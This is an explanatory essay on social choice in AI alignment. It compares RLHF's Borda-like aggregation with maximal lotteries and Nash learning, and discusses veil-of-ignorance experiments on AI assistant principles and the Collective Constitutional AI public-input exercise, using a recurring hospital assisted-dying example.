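The hospital could instead follow A in 45 weeks out of every hundred and B in the other 55. The average payoffs would be 45 and 55, the same as under the draw, and both camps would still prefer following C every week. Neither camp would have to live permanently with the result of one unlucky draw. But for a patient who raises the subject only once, the policy would depend on the week she asked.

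## Maximal lotteries for language models

Random dictatorship gives every camp a chance to decide, even if a large majority rejects what it wants. A maximal lottery, by contrast, chooses the option that wins a majority vote against each of the others, and randomises only when there is no such option. Some researchers want language models to follow this rule instead of the one that RLHF applies when labellers disagree.

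### How RLHF counts votes

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that wins a majority vote against every other. The Borda count, which here gives two points for each first place and one for each second, picks red, with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2.

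RLHF follows the Borda count because of how developers fit the reward model's scores. They usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option a score *r* and predicts that a labeller will choose *a* over *b* with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as *a*'s lead grows. The developer looks for the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely. These scores satisfy, for every option *a*,

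sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of p(a, b),

where *b* runs over the other options and p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*. The right side is *a*'s Borda points per voter. The left side is larger for options with higher scores, so the scores must put the options in Borda order.

In the colour example, the best scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. With these scores, the model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. It also predicts that 82% prefer red to green, but everyone does. The two errors cancel out in red's total.

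The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two options and a separate score for every option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when these assumptions don't hold. If some answers come up more often than others, beating the common ones counts for more. Real reward models calculate all their scores from shared parameters, and can rank an answer above one that every labeller prefers to it. Many developers also replace divided votes with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This amounts to Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise votes they win, and it would choose blue.

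This result covers only the scores, so it predicts the language model's answers only if developers optimise the model hard enough that it almost always gives the top-scoring answer. Otherwise the model can behave more like a randomly sampled labeller.

### A game of majority votes

Some groups have no Condorcet winner. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The three colours also tie under the Borda count, with three points each.

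The matrix of majority margins records these votes. Each entry is the number of people who prefer the row's colour minus the number who prefer the column's.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Blue | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The matrix also defines a game. Two players each name a colour without knowing the other's choice, and the first player wins the number of points in the matrix from the second. The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss. A player may choose at random, so a strategy is a lottery over the colours. If M(a, b) is the margin of *a* over *b*, a maximal lottery is a lottery *p* for which

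sum over a and b of p(a) × q(b) × M(a, b) ≥ 0

for every lottery *q*. In other words, no other lottery beats it in expected votes. At least one such lottery always exists, and a computer can find it quickly when the list of options is short.

For Ana, Bob and Carla, let *r*, *b* and *g* be the probabilities of red, blue and green. The lottery's expected margin is *g* − *b* against an opponent who always names red, *r* − *g* against one who always names blue, and *b* − *r* against one who always names green. None of these margins can be negative in a maximal lottery, so *g* ≥ *b* ≥ *r* ≥ *g*, and all three probabilities must be equal. The maximal lottery therefore gives each colour one third, as in rock-paper-scissors.

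Arrow proved that no method of ranking three or more options from people's rankings alone can meet all five of his conditions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that applies such conditions to lotteries over options. Given some assumptions about how people compare lotteries, exactly one method follows unanimous preferences, ignores irrelevant options and treats all voters alike, and it ranks the maximal lottery first.

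This is consistent with Arrow's theorem because the method gives up one of his conditions, a consistent ranking of the colours. The majority still prefers red to blue, blue to green and green to red, and the method guarantees only that some lottery is unbeaten. It also counts only how often one lottery gives a person something she prefers, not how much she prefers it. An and Du (2026) write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that such theorems are suggestive for language models but not decisive. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a model can produce a vast number of related answers and keeps changing as developers collect feedback.

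### Nash learning from human feedback

With so many possible answers, nobody can write out the matrix. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, trains a model to predict the probability P that a person will prefer one answer to another. It then looks for the language model π that solves

max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that someone prefers an answer from π to an answer from a rival model π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of the game between the two models, and has nothing to do with the Nash bargaining solution. The expected margin per person is 2P − 1, so the same π is also a maximal lottery over answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this, provided that people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random. In practice the method only approximates a maximal lottery, because P is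 an estimate, developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, and training pits it against versions of itself rather than every possible rival.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, by asking for its favourite colour. For each experiment they generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly picking two colours and a member of an invented population, then recording which colour that person preferred. They trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a variant of Nash learning.

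| Population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, close to 100% | Blue, close to 100% |
| The same five people without green | Blue, close to 100% | Blue, close to 100% |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | Green, 100% | About 33% each |

Adding green, which nobody ranks first, changed the RLHF model's choice from blue to red. When the preferences form a cycle, all three colours tie under the Borda count, so small chance variations in sampling and training were enough to make the RLHF model always choose green.

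These results match the theory, but the test was easy for self-play. The researchers gave it the actual percentages from the data instead of a learned preference model, removed the penalty for leaving the starting point, and had a tenth of each training batch sample the three colours evenly. The experiments show that the method can solve a game with three options when it has the votes. Two earlier studies of written summaries also favoured methods of this family over RLHF, but another language model judged the summaries, so the studies tested general quality more than the handling of disagreement. There is further reason for caution because, as An and Du describe, neural networks that imitate voting rules often picked the right winners but broke the principles that define the rule, especially on unfamiliar votes.

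### The hospital's majority

In the hospital, B beats A by 55 votes to 45 and beats C by the same margin. Any lottery that picks B with probability *b* < 1 loses to B by 10 × (1 − *b*) votes on average, so the maximal lottery must pick B with certainty, and camp 1 gets nothing. As with the Borda count, higher ratings for C would not change the result, and neither would having 51 members in camp 2 and 49 in camp 1.

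In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, without ties, Nash learning randomises exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. They see this as a way to preserve minority preferences, because Condorcet winners become rare as the number of possible answers grows. But the finding that they become rare assumes that each person's ranking is an independent random draw from the same distribution. When they simulated three options, with random shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings, there was no Condorcet winner about 6% of the time.

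Two camps with opposite rankings never produce a cycle, because the larger camp wins every majority vote. Adding more answers doesn't help camp 1 either. If everyone in camp 2 prefers every version of B to all answers that aren't versions of B, each version of B beats those answers by at least 55 to 45. The lottery can then mix only versions of B, so patients might hear different wordings of the majority's policy but never the minority's.

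Camp 1 does get a chance if camp 2 splits. Suppose 35 of camp 2's members rank B, A, C, because they think an answer that gives both sides is the worst thing to offer a dying person, and the other 20 rank C, B, A. Camp 1's 45 members still rank A, C, B. B then beats A by 55 to 45, C beats B by 65 to 35, and A beats C by 80 to 20. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the maximal lottery gives A 30%, B 60% and C 10%. A's chance has risen from zero to 30% even though camp 1 hasn't changed. The rule randomises among the options in a cycle, not between a majority's choice and a minority's, and the probabilities don't measure how many people support each option.

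The split also gives camp 1 a reason to lie. If five of its members falsely rank C first and A second, A's margin over C falls from 60 to 50. The lottery becomes about 33% A, 56% B and 11% C, so ranking A lower makes A, their real favourite, more likely to be chosen. The example also shows that maximal lotteries violate monotonicity, the condition that moving an option up someone's ranking should never reduce its chance of being chosen.

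### For and against following the majority

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a model should choose blue because most people prefer it to each alternative. Choosing red would overrule three people out of five. Red wins under Borda only because green is an option, so whoever decides which answers labellers compare can change the winner. This matters for language models because they can word the same answer in many ways. Exact copies of an option don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can.

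Another argument for maximal lotteries is that they limit the loss of welfare. Halpern and colleagues report that if each labeller gives one anonymous comparison, a maximal lottery has nearly the smallest possible worst-case loss. When η, which measures how reliably labellers choose the answer they rate higher, is large, the best achievable welfare is at most about η/2 times what the lottery achieves. For RLHF without a penalty, this ratio can reach at least about η. But the bound assumes that everyone's utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1, and bargaining was meant to avoid that sort of comparison between people. The guarantee also weakens without limit as η grows.

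The colour example can support red just as well, because nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last. Suppose the three people who like blue rate it at 100, red at 90 and green at 0, and the other two rate red at 100, green at 50 and blue at 0. Red's total is 470 and blue's is 300, and a bargain that starts from everyone's worst outcome would also reject blue. If the three rated red at 10 instead, red's total would be only 230. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings cannot distinguish them. The Borda count treats a preference between two options as stronger when another option is ranked between them, which is a crude guess but at least gives compromises some credit.

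Majority rule is easiest to accept when people who lose one vote can expect to win others. Camp 1 would lose every vote on this question, however small the majority against it. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that under both RLHF and Nash learning, even the slightest majority gets its preferred option every time, and a tiny shift in opinion can reverse the result. They want each option's probability to be at least a fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first.

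Random dictatorship meets this standard exactly, but pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to carry it out. Suppose 45 people ranked the hospital's options C, A, B, another 45 ranked them B, A, C, and 10 ranked them B, C, A. Every pairwise vote would have the same result as in the original case, but C would have the 45 first choices instead of A. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate which shares of first choices could have produced the comparisons and build a model from those estimates. Their method has a setting that moves it from proportionality towards always choosing the Condorcet winner.

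Changing the payoffs of the game doesn't solve the problem. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the payoff be almost any function of the share of people who prefer one answer to another. A wide range of these functions still selects the Condorcet winner, so the method tolerates errors in the estimated shares as long as the direction of each majority is right. But no smooth function guarantees that the model's answers will match the spread of people's preferences. Letting the patient ask again doesn't help either, because every answer in the hospital example would be B. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies models that offer several answers, and proves that drawing more of them from the Nash solution doesn't achieve its standard of serving everyone.

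*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when maximal lotteries are used to choose between models. On LMArena, a leaderboard built from users' comparisons of answers, the maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best overall but left a large gap for users of some languages. The result can also depend heavily on the mix of users. In one example, English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin. Model 1 gets 100% of the probability if 51% of users speak English, but just under 50% if 49% do.

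Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst result across a range of possible populations. On LMArena, it spread its probability over four models and raised the win rate for the worst-served language group. In the hospital example, a robust lottery that guards against every possible mix of the two camps would choose A or B with equal probability and never C, even if camp 1 had only five members. If the hospital were instead sure that camp 1 made up 42% to 48% of the population, the robust lottery would always choose B.

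## Veil-of-ignorance experiments on how an AI should share its help

Voting rules and lotteries start from preferences that people form knowing who they are and what they stand to gain. Behind a veil of ignorance, people choose a rule without knowing which position they will hold under it, so they can't shape it to suit themselves. Rawls and Harsanyi both used this idea but disagreed about what people would choose. In 2023, a team based mainly at the AI company DeepMind tested the idea by having people choose a principle for an AI assistant.

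### Rawls's veil and the maximin choice

Rawls called the imagined situation behind the veil the original position. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, the parties don't know their class, race, gender, talents or religion, or any particular facts about their society, but they do know general facts from psychology, economics and other sciences. They must agree unanimously on one conception of justice from a list that includes several forms of utilitarianism. Each party tries to do as well as she can for herself and whatever she cares about. But since she could end up in any position, she has to consider how a principle would treat people in all of them.

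Rawls expected the parties to reject utilitarianism and choose two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and, under what he called the difference principle, allows inequalities in income and power only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. He based his argument for this choice on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of any other. Someone who follows this rule chooses as if an enemy were going to assign her place in society.

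Rawls didn't recommend maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome, for ordinary decisions. He thought it was reasonable when people have no good basis for estimating probabilities, when the option it selects is acceptable and they care little about gaining more, and when the alternatives could turn out unacceptably badly. He later said the lack of probabilities mattered least. In the original position, the choice is final and affects everything a person might care about, and under a utilitarian principle she could lose her basic liberties if removing them raised total welfare.

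### Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) praised the original position, a version of which he had used in the 1950s, but rejected maximin. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore requires staying in New York, however unlikely a crash is, and applied consistently it would also rule out ever crossing a street.

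Harsanyi thought Rawls's difference principle also failed in ethics. In his example, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. On Harsanyi's reading, the principle gives the drug to the cancer patient because he is worse off. Rawls meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for choices between patients, so the example may not count against it. But it's a fair warning to anyone who wants an AI assistant to follow the principle case by case.

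In Harsanyi's own version, the chooser assumes that she has the same chance of being each of the *n* people affected, and she maximises her expected utility. If Uᵢ(x) is person *i*'s utility under arrangement *x*, her expected utility is

(1/n) × [U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + Uₙ(x)],

which is the average welfare of the group. This is his argument for the equal weights that his aggregation theorem left open.

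Rawls objected that the parties have no grounds for assigning these probabilities. Harsanyi replied that a rational chooser can't avoid assigning some. If someone chooses between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if he loses, her choice implies a view about whether his chance of winning is above or below one half. Similarly, a maximin chooser acts as if she were nearly certain to be the worst-off person, and Harsanyi saw no rational justification for that. He added that everyone except the worst-off could complain about an ancestor who had chosen this way.

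Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two models express different moral ideals and that neither side has simply made a technical mistake in decision theory. He takes Rawls's model to represent autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, and Harsanyi's to represent impersonality. Harsanyi's paper gives this reading some support in a footnote, where he says that the equal chance can also express the purely moral principle that everyone's interests should have the same weight from the start.

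### Two choosers in the hospital

The hospital example shows that the veil alone doesn't determine the answer. Someone who might be any of the hundred people has a 45% chance of being in camp 1 and a 55% chance of being in camp 2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility in camp 1 | 100 | 0 | 48 |
| Utility in camp 2 | 0 | 100 | 56 |
| Average, which Harsanyi's chooser maximises | 45 | 55 | 52.4 |
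| Worst position, which a maximin chooser maximises | 0 | 0 | 48 |

Harsanyi's chooser picks B and the maximin chooser picks C, although both have the same options and the same information. If lotteries were available, the maximin chooser would prefer one with about a 93% chance of C and a 7% chance of A, which is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

A chooser needs only a little caution to prefer C to B. Someone who scored each policy by giving 94% of the weight to its average and 6% to its worst position would already prefer C. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a similar rule, which gives worse positions extra weight without considering only the worst. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* objects that her defence depends on a version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption, which the paper rejects.

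Both choosers have to compare different people's utilities. If camp 1's ratings are multiplied by 1.5, Harsanyi's chooser switches to A. The maximin chooser still takes C, but her choice depends on how well off the two camps are to begin with. If members of camp 1 were 60 points better off than the table indicates, whatever the hospital did, the lowest utility would be 60 under B and 56 under C, so she would switch to B. Rawls hoped to avoid measuring utility. He instead compared people's shares of primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life.

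Rawls also probably wouldn't have recommended maximin for this decision, because the chooser knows the size of each camp, the hospital can change its policy later, and a member of camp 1 who gets 48 points from C cares a great deal about the 52 more she could gain from A.

### Harvesting trees with an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested how the veil affects which principle people choose for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Participants played in groups of four. Each player harvested trees in a separate field and earned a bonus for every tree in it. The experimenters assigned the fields at random, and some had far more trees than others.

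Each participant chose one of two principles for an AI assistant that would add to the harvest. Under the worst-off principle, the assistant would collect trees for "the players who are most disadvantaged". Under the maximising principle, it would "collect as many trees as possible", which meant working in the densest fields. Participants in the control group learned which field was theirs before choosing, and those behind the veil learned afterwards. The choice was anonymous, and no other player had a say in it.

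The maximising principle produced more trees in total, so it gave a participant behind the veil a higher expected harvest. Someone who reasoned as Harsanyi proposed and valued every extra tree equally would have chosen it, but most participants behind the veil chose the worst-off principle.

| Study | Difference from study 1 | Recruited | Odds ratio for choosing the worst-off principle (95% interval) |
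|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger sample | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Real-time game with an avatar | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Neutral labels for the principles | 235 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing the worst-off principle were 2.6 times as high behind the veil as in the control group. If half the control group had chosen it, about 72% of the veil group would have done so. The ratio of 9.3 would correspond to 90%, but it comes from a small study and its interval is very wide. Studies 2 and 3, which were much larger and preregistered, are a better guide to the size of the effect.

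### Whether people keep their choice

Rawls thought people who chose a principle behind the veil would still endorse it after learning who they were. To test this, Weidinger and colleagues randomly gave each participant a new field after the harvest and asked which principle they would choose in another, hypothetical round. The test focused on people who had benefited from their chosen principle but, with the new field, would do better under the other one.

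| Kept their original principle in study 2, against their interest | Behind the veil | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Had chosen the worst-off principle | 66% | 30% |
| Had chosen the maximising principle | 29% | 33% |

In studies 1 to 3, participants who had chosen behind the veil were more likely than the control group to keep their principle when it went against their interest. Studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference. In study 2, only participants who had chosen to help the worst-off were more likely to keep their principle. Those who had chosen to maximise the harvest mostly abandoned that principle once it stopped benefiting them, as the control group did.

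The gap between 66% and 30% probably overstates how much the veil strengthened anyone's commitment. The control participants in this comparison had all chosen the worst-off principle knowing that they had a poor field. Many may have chosen it because it paid them more, which gave them a reason to switch when they got a better field. Participants behind the veil couldn't have chosen it for that reason, so some difference would appear even if the veil had no effect on how strongly people held their principles. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping the principle.

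### Fairness or insurance

People might help the worst-off because they think it's fair, or because they fear being the worst-off themselves. Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to explain their choice. Raters then marked whether each explanation mentioned fairness or equality, without knowing which group the participant was in. In study 1, these mentions accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, on a standard measure of fit for choices between two options. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political views for 2.5% on a liberal-to-conservative scale and 1.0% on a left-to-right scale.

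These figures make it unlikely that the veil simply brought out people's politics, but they are weaker evidence that fairness caused the choices. Participants explained their choices after seeing the result, and someone who has just told an assistant to help the disadvantaged is likely to mention fairness whatever her original motive. Her general attitude to risk is only loosely connected to a game about trees. One participant, explaining that he or she hadn't known which field to expect, wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone," which could describe either a concern for fairness or caution about risk.

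Study 4 makes the motive harder to identify. Participants knew that the other players were bots, so nobody else could gain or lose, yet the veil still made them more likely to choose the worst-off principle. This looks more like guarding against ending up worst off than like fairness. But mentions of fairness accounted for 29.8% of the variation, compared with 8.9% for attitudes to risk, so some people seem to have applied a rule about fairness anyway.

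Other experiments also give mixed evidence. Bjerk (2016), in *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance*, found that preferences about redistribution became more extreme as people grew more certain of their incomes. He concluded that most people supported redistribution as insurance against bad luck rather than to make incomes more equal. But Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch in which people behind the veil gave the worst-off more priority when the choice affected others than when it affected only themselves, a difference that insurance alone wouldn't explain.

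The wording of the principles may matter as much as the veil. In study 5, participants saw the same bar charts, but the principles were called "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no significant effect on which one they chose. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words to start reasoning morally. The original descriptions may also have favoured one answer, since one mentioned disadvantaged players and the other only trees. Study 5 can't show which explanation is right. With only 196 people in the analysis, it could also have missed an effect as small as those in studies 2 and 3.

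All five studies recruited only UK residents. The other players were always bots, although participants in every study except the fourth believed they were people. The largest possible harvest bonus was £1.50. At least two of Rawls's three conditions for using maximin did not hold. Players could estimate their chances because they knew the fields were assigned at random, and neither principle could lead to a result that was hard to accept. The choices fit his prediction that people would favour the worst-off, but they can't confirm the reasoning that led him to it.

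### A floor instead of maximin

Participants in the tree task could choose only between helping the worst-off and maximising the total. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, had offered more options. They ran 98 experiments with groups of students in Canada, the United States and Poland, who considered four principles for distributing income:

1. Make the lowest income as high as possible.
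2. Make the average income as high as possible.
3. Make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.
4. Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

In the basic version, five students discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then picked an income distribution that fitted the principle and gave each student a random place in it. According to *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which adapts the experiment for AI agents, the students had earlier practised with five income classes whose probabilities they knew. The stakes in those practice rounds were also small, since students received one dollar for every $10,000 of income.

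Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose to make the lowest income as high as possible, the principle Rawls predicted they would choose. Ten chose to maximise the average, as Harsanyi's argument would suggest, and about 78% combined a high average with a guaranteed minimum. One student wanted to be rich but didn't want to feel that other people were going hungry. Only seven of the 83 groups that needed unanimity failed to reach it. All seven were in Poland, where the experimenters had asked for a vote after five minutes, whereas groups usually talked for about 25.

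Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that Rawls's arguments supported a strategy of insurance. A homeowner insures against fire because losing her house would be a calamity, but that doesn't commit her to giving up every other benefit to make the worst case slightly better. A guaranteed minimum follows the same logic. Wolf and Lenger (2013) also found, in *Choosing Inequality*, that participants generally accepted stark inequality as long as the income floor was strong.

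Many people who chose the worst-off principle in the tree task may have wanted something else. Suppose the assistant could give four people harvests of (8, 10, 20, 30) by helping the worst-off, (2, 5, 35, 50) by maximising the total, or (7, 9, 30, 40) by a third method. Someone who wants the largest total that leaves nobody below 6 would take the third method. If it weren't available, she would choose to help the worst-off, and her choice would count as support for that principle. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing mixed principles of this kind, as well as equal benefits for everyone. Their results show that the veil can turn people against pure maximisation, but they don't show that people behind it want the worst-off principle.

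People who agree on a guaranteed minimum could still disagree about how high it should be. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American universities but $19,700 in Warsaw. In the hospital, any floor above 0 and no higher than 48 would select C, while a floor of 50 would rule out all three policies.

The direction of the veil's effect may also depend on what people are deciding. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Huang, Greene and Bazerman titled "Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good". A person with an equal chance of being anyone involved has a clear reason to save more lives rather than fewer. The results for trees and incomes may not carry over to an assistant that gives medical advice.

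### Hiding people's values as well as their positions

The tree task has a more basic limitation as a guide to conflicting values. It hid participants' positions but not their values, and they all wanted trees, so they disagreed at most about who should get more.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students also knew who they were, and one said during the discussion that he expected to make "a hell of a lot of money" by his fifties. The researchers therefore checked whether background explained the groups' choices. Under similar conditions, all 14 North American groups and 9 of the 12 Polish groups chose a guaranteed minimum, although the students differed in age, finances and attitudes. This suggests that people from different backgrounds can agree on how to share money, which almost everyone finds useful. It is much weaker evidence that people can agree when they disagree over what is valuable.

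In the hospital example, hiding only people's positions would leave the vote at 45 to 55. Even if none of the hundred people knew whether they would be patients, relatives or nurses, members of camp 1 would still believe that deliberately ending a life is wrong and choose A, and members of camp 2 would still choose B.

The two philosophers' versions of the veil deal with values differently. Harsanyi's is a thin veil, behind which the chooser knows what everyone wants but not which person she will be. She imagines being in each person's circumstances with that person's tastes. In Harsanyi's example, a dormitory serves its students a lot of fish, and whether this is fair to them depends on whether they like fish, not on whether the person judging does. To compare one person's utility with another's, he assumes that the same psychological laws govern everyone. On this assumption, I would have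 your preferences if I had your biology and life history, so comparing our utilities means comparing two lives I might have led.

This doesn't remove the problem of scale. A chooser with complete knowledge of psychology could work out exactly how a member of camp 1 would choose between gambles, but not whether to multiply that person's ratings by 1.5.

Moral convictions also differ from a taste for fish. A member of camp 1 can accept that she would have supported B if she had been raised differently, but she would say that she would then have been wrong. So she has no reason to treat the chance of having held the other view as a point in B's favour. Rawls raised a related objection, that the thin veil gives weight to preferences produced by an unjust society, such as racial prejudice.

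Rawls's own veil hides people's values from them. In *Justice as Fairness*, he writes that the parties "do not know their conceptions of the good". Critics including Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel objected that nobody can rationally choose ethical principles without knowing their ultimate aims.

Rawls replied that people can know what they will need without knowing their aims. Whatever someone wants from life, she will want safety and a society that doesn't fall into chaos. She will also want the chance to develop her abilities to plan her life and act justly, and enough primary goods, including rights, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the objection that nobody could really forget so much by explaining that the original position is a way of reasoning that sets some facts aside, much as a mathematician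 ignores facts about herself when working on a proof.

This is a good answer for questions about income and basic liberties. Someone who might belong to either camp has reason to want freedom of conscience and the right to refuse assisted dying for herself. But the choice between A, B and C also depends on camp 1's belief that a hospital shouldn't help to end lives, even for patients who ask. That belief isn't about camp 1's own share of rights or income, so a chooser who considers only primary goods can't take it into account. Kis, in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, points out that Rawls's approach requires primary goods to be neutral. Their neutrality is questionable in the hospital, because the freedom to decide for oneself is also camp 2's central value.

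An experiment can't make people forget their convictions, but it could ask them to act for someone else. Each participant might choose a policy for a stranger drawn at random from the two camps and be paid according to how the stranger rated it. This would give participants a reason to take both camps' values seriously. But the veil would be thin, and the experimenters would need a common scale to convert different strangers' ratings into money.

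### Language models as choosers

*Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models invert Rawls's veil of ignorance, even though they might seem better suited to the original position because they have no class or income to forget. Models learn from the writing of people with many different identities, which the paper calls a "view from everywhere", whereas Rawls removed knowledge of identity. The paper's central question is whether learning this way produces a recognisable form of impartial ethical reasoning.

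Experiments of this kind have begun to appear. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* adapts Frohlich and Oppenheimer's study by replacing the students with AI agents. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compares how models and people divide resources when they have a stake in the outcome, whereas earlier work mostly asked models to divide resources between other people. *Fair Like Us?* doesn't use a veil, but a test of the veil needs the same first-person role because the chooser is supposed to decide what she would accept for herself.

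A model in that role still has much less at stake than a person, because nothing happens to it if it lands in the poorest income class, so it has no need for insurance. It has probably also read about Rawls, Harsanyi and earlier experiments, and might be repeating what it read when it supports a guaranteed minimum. Researchers could check by changing the setting and the names of the principles and seeing whether the model made the same choice.

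A model is also not ignorant of conceptions of the good in the way Rawls intended. It has learned about them from text, and the share of text expressing each view may not match the share of people who hold it. Suppose camp 2 had written three quarters of the texts about assisted dying in a model's training data. If the model treated each text as an equally likely point of view, it would choose as if it had a 75% chance of belonging to camp 2 instead of 55%.

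## Public-input constitutions for language models

No one could hold a vote on every situation a language model might face, so some developers write a list of general principles, called a constitution, and train the model to follow it. People who don't work for the developer can also write the constitution.

### Training on written principles

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced constitutional training in 2022 as a variation on RLHF. In the first stage, a model answers provocative prompts, criticises its answers against a principle and rewrites them, and the developer fine-tunes it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle. A typical principle is "Choose the response that is most respectful." Training then works much as in RLHF, except that the grader's choices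 replace human labellers' comparisons about harmlessness, while humans still supply the comparisons about helpfulness.

The grader applies one principle at a time, drawn at random from the list. If an idea appears in two principles, the grader applies it twice as often, and the method has no other way to rank principles that conflict. Suppose a constitution required the hospital's assistant to respect patients' autonomy and to discourage self-harm. On a prompt about assisted dying, the first principle would favour an open answer and the second might favour a guarded one. The trained model's behaviour would depend on how often each principle came up and how the grader interpreted it.

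In 2023, Anthropic's employees decided what went into Claude's constitution, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That year the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies how the public can shape AI, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to draft a different one. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in detail in *Collective Constitutional AI*. An earlier Anthropic blog post of the same name lists many of the judgement calls behind it.

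### Choosing a public and giving it examples

To find participants, the two organisations considered advertising on social media and recruiting through groups such as Black in AI, but settled on a sample representative of US adults in age, gender, income and geography. The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 people, but its tools could not balance the sample by race. The exercise also left out everyone outside the United States.

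A screening test further limited the sample to people who had read news about generative AI in the previous four months and discussed it with friends or family in the previous month. Pilots without this filter had produced confused and off-topic contributions. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than most Americans.

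Participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source website where people vote on each other's short statements. They can agree, disagree or pass, but they can't reply. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues report in *Polis* (2021) that people in Taiwan had used the site to deliberate on issues including the regulation of Uber. In this exercise, participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own.

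The team wrote 21 seed statements to show participants what a suitable statement looked like, including seven inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made no material difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But the seeds seem to have had a larger role, since at least nine of them reappear in the final document in nearly the same words, alone or merged with other statements. Five of those nine were among the seven inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants might have proposed some of them anyway, since most people already think an AI should not be racist or sexist.

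### What the moderators removed

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. Both accounts give this average as 34, which is the number of votes per statement. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

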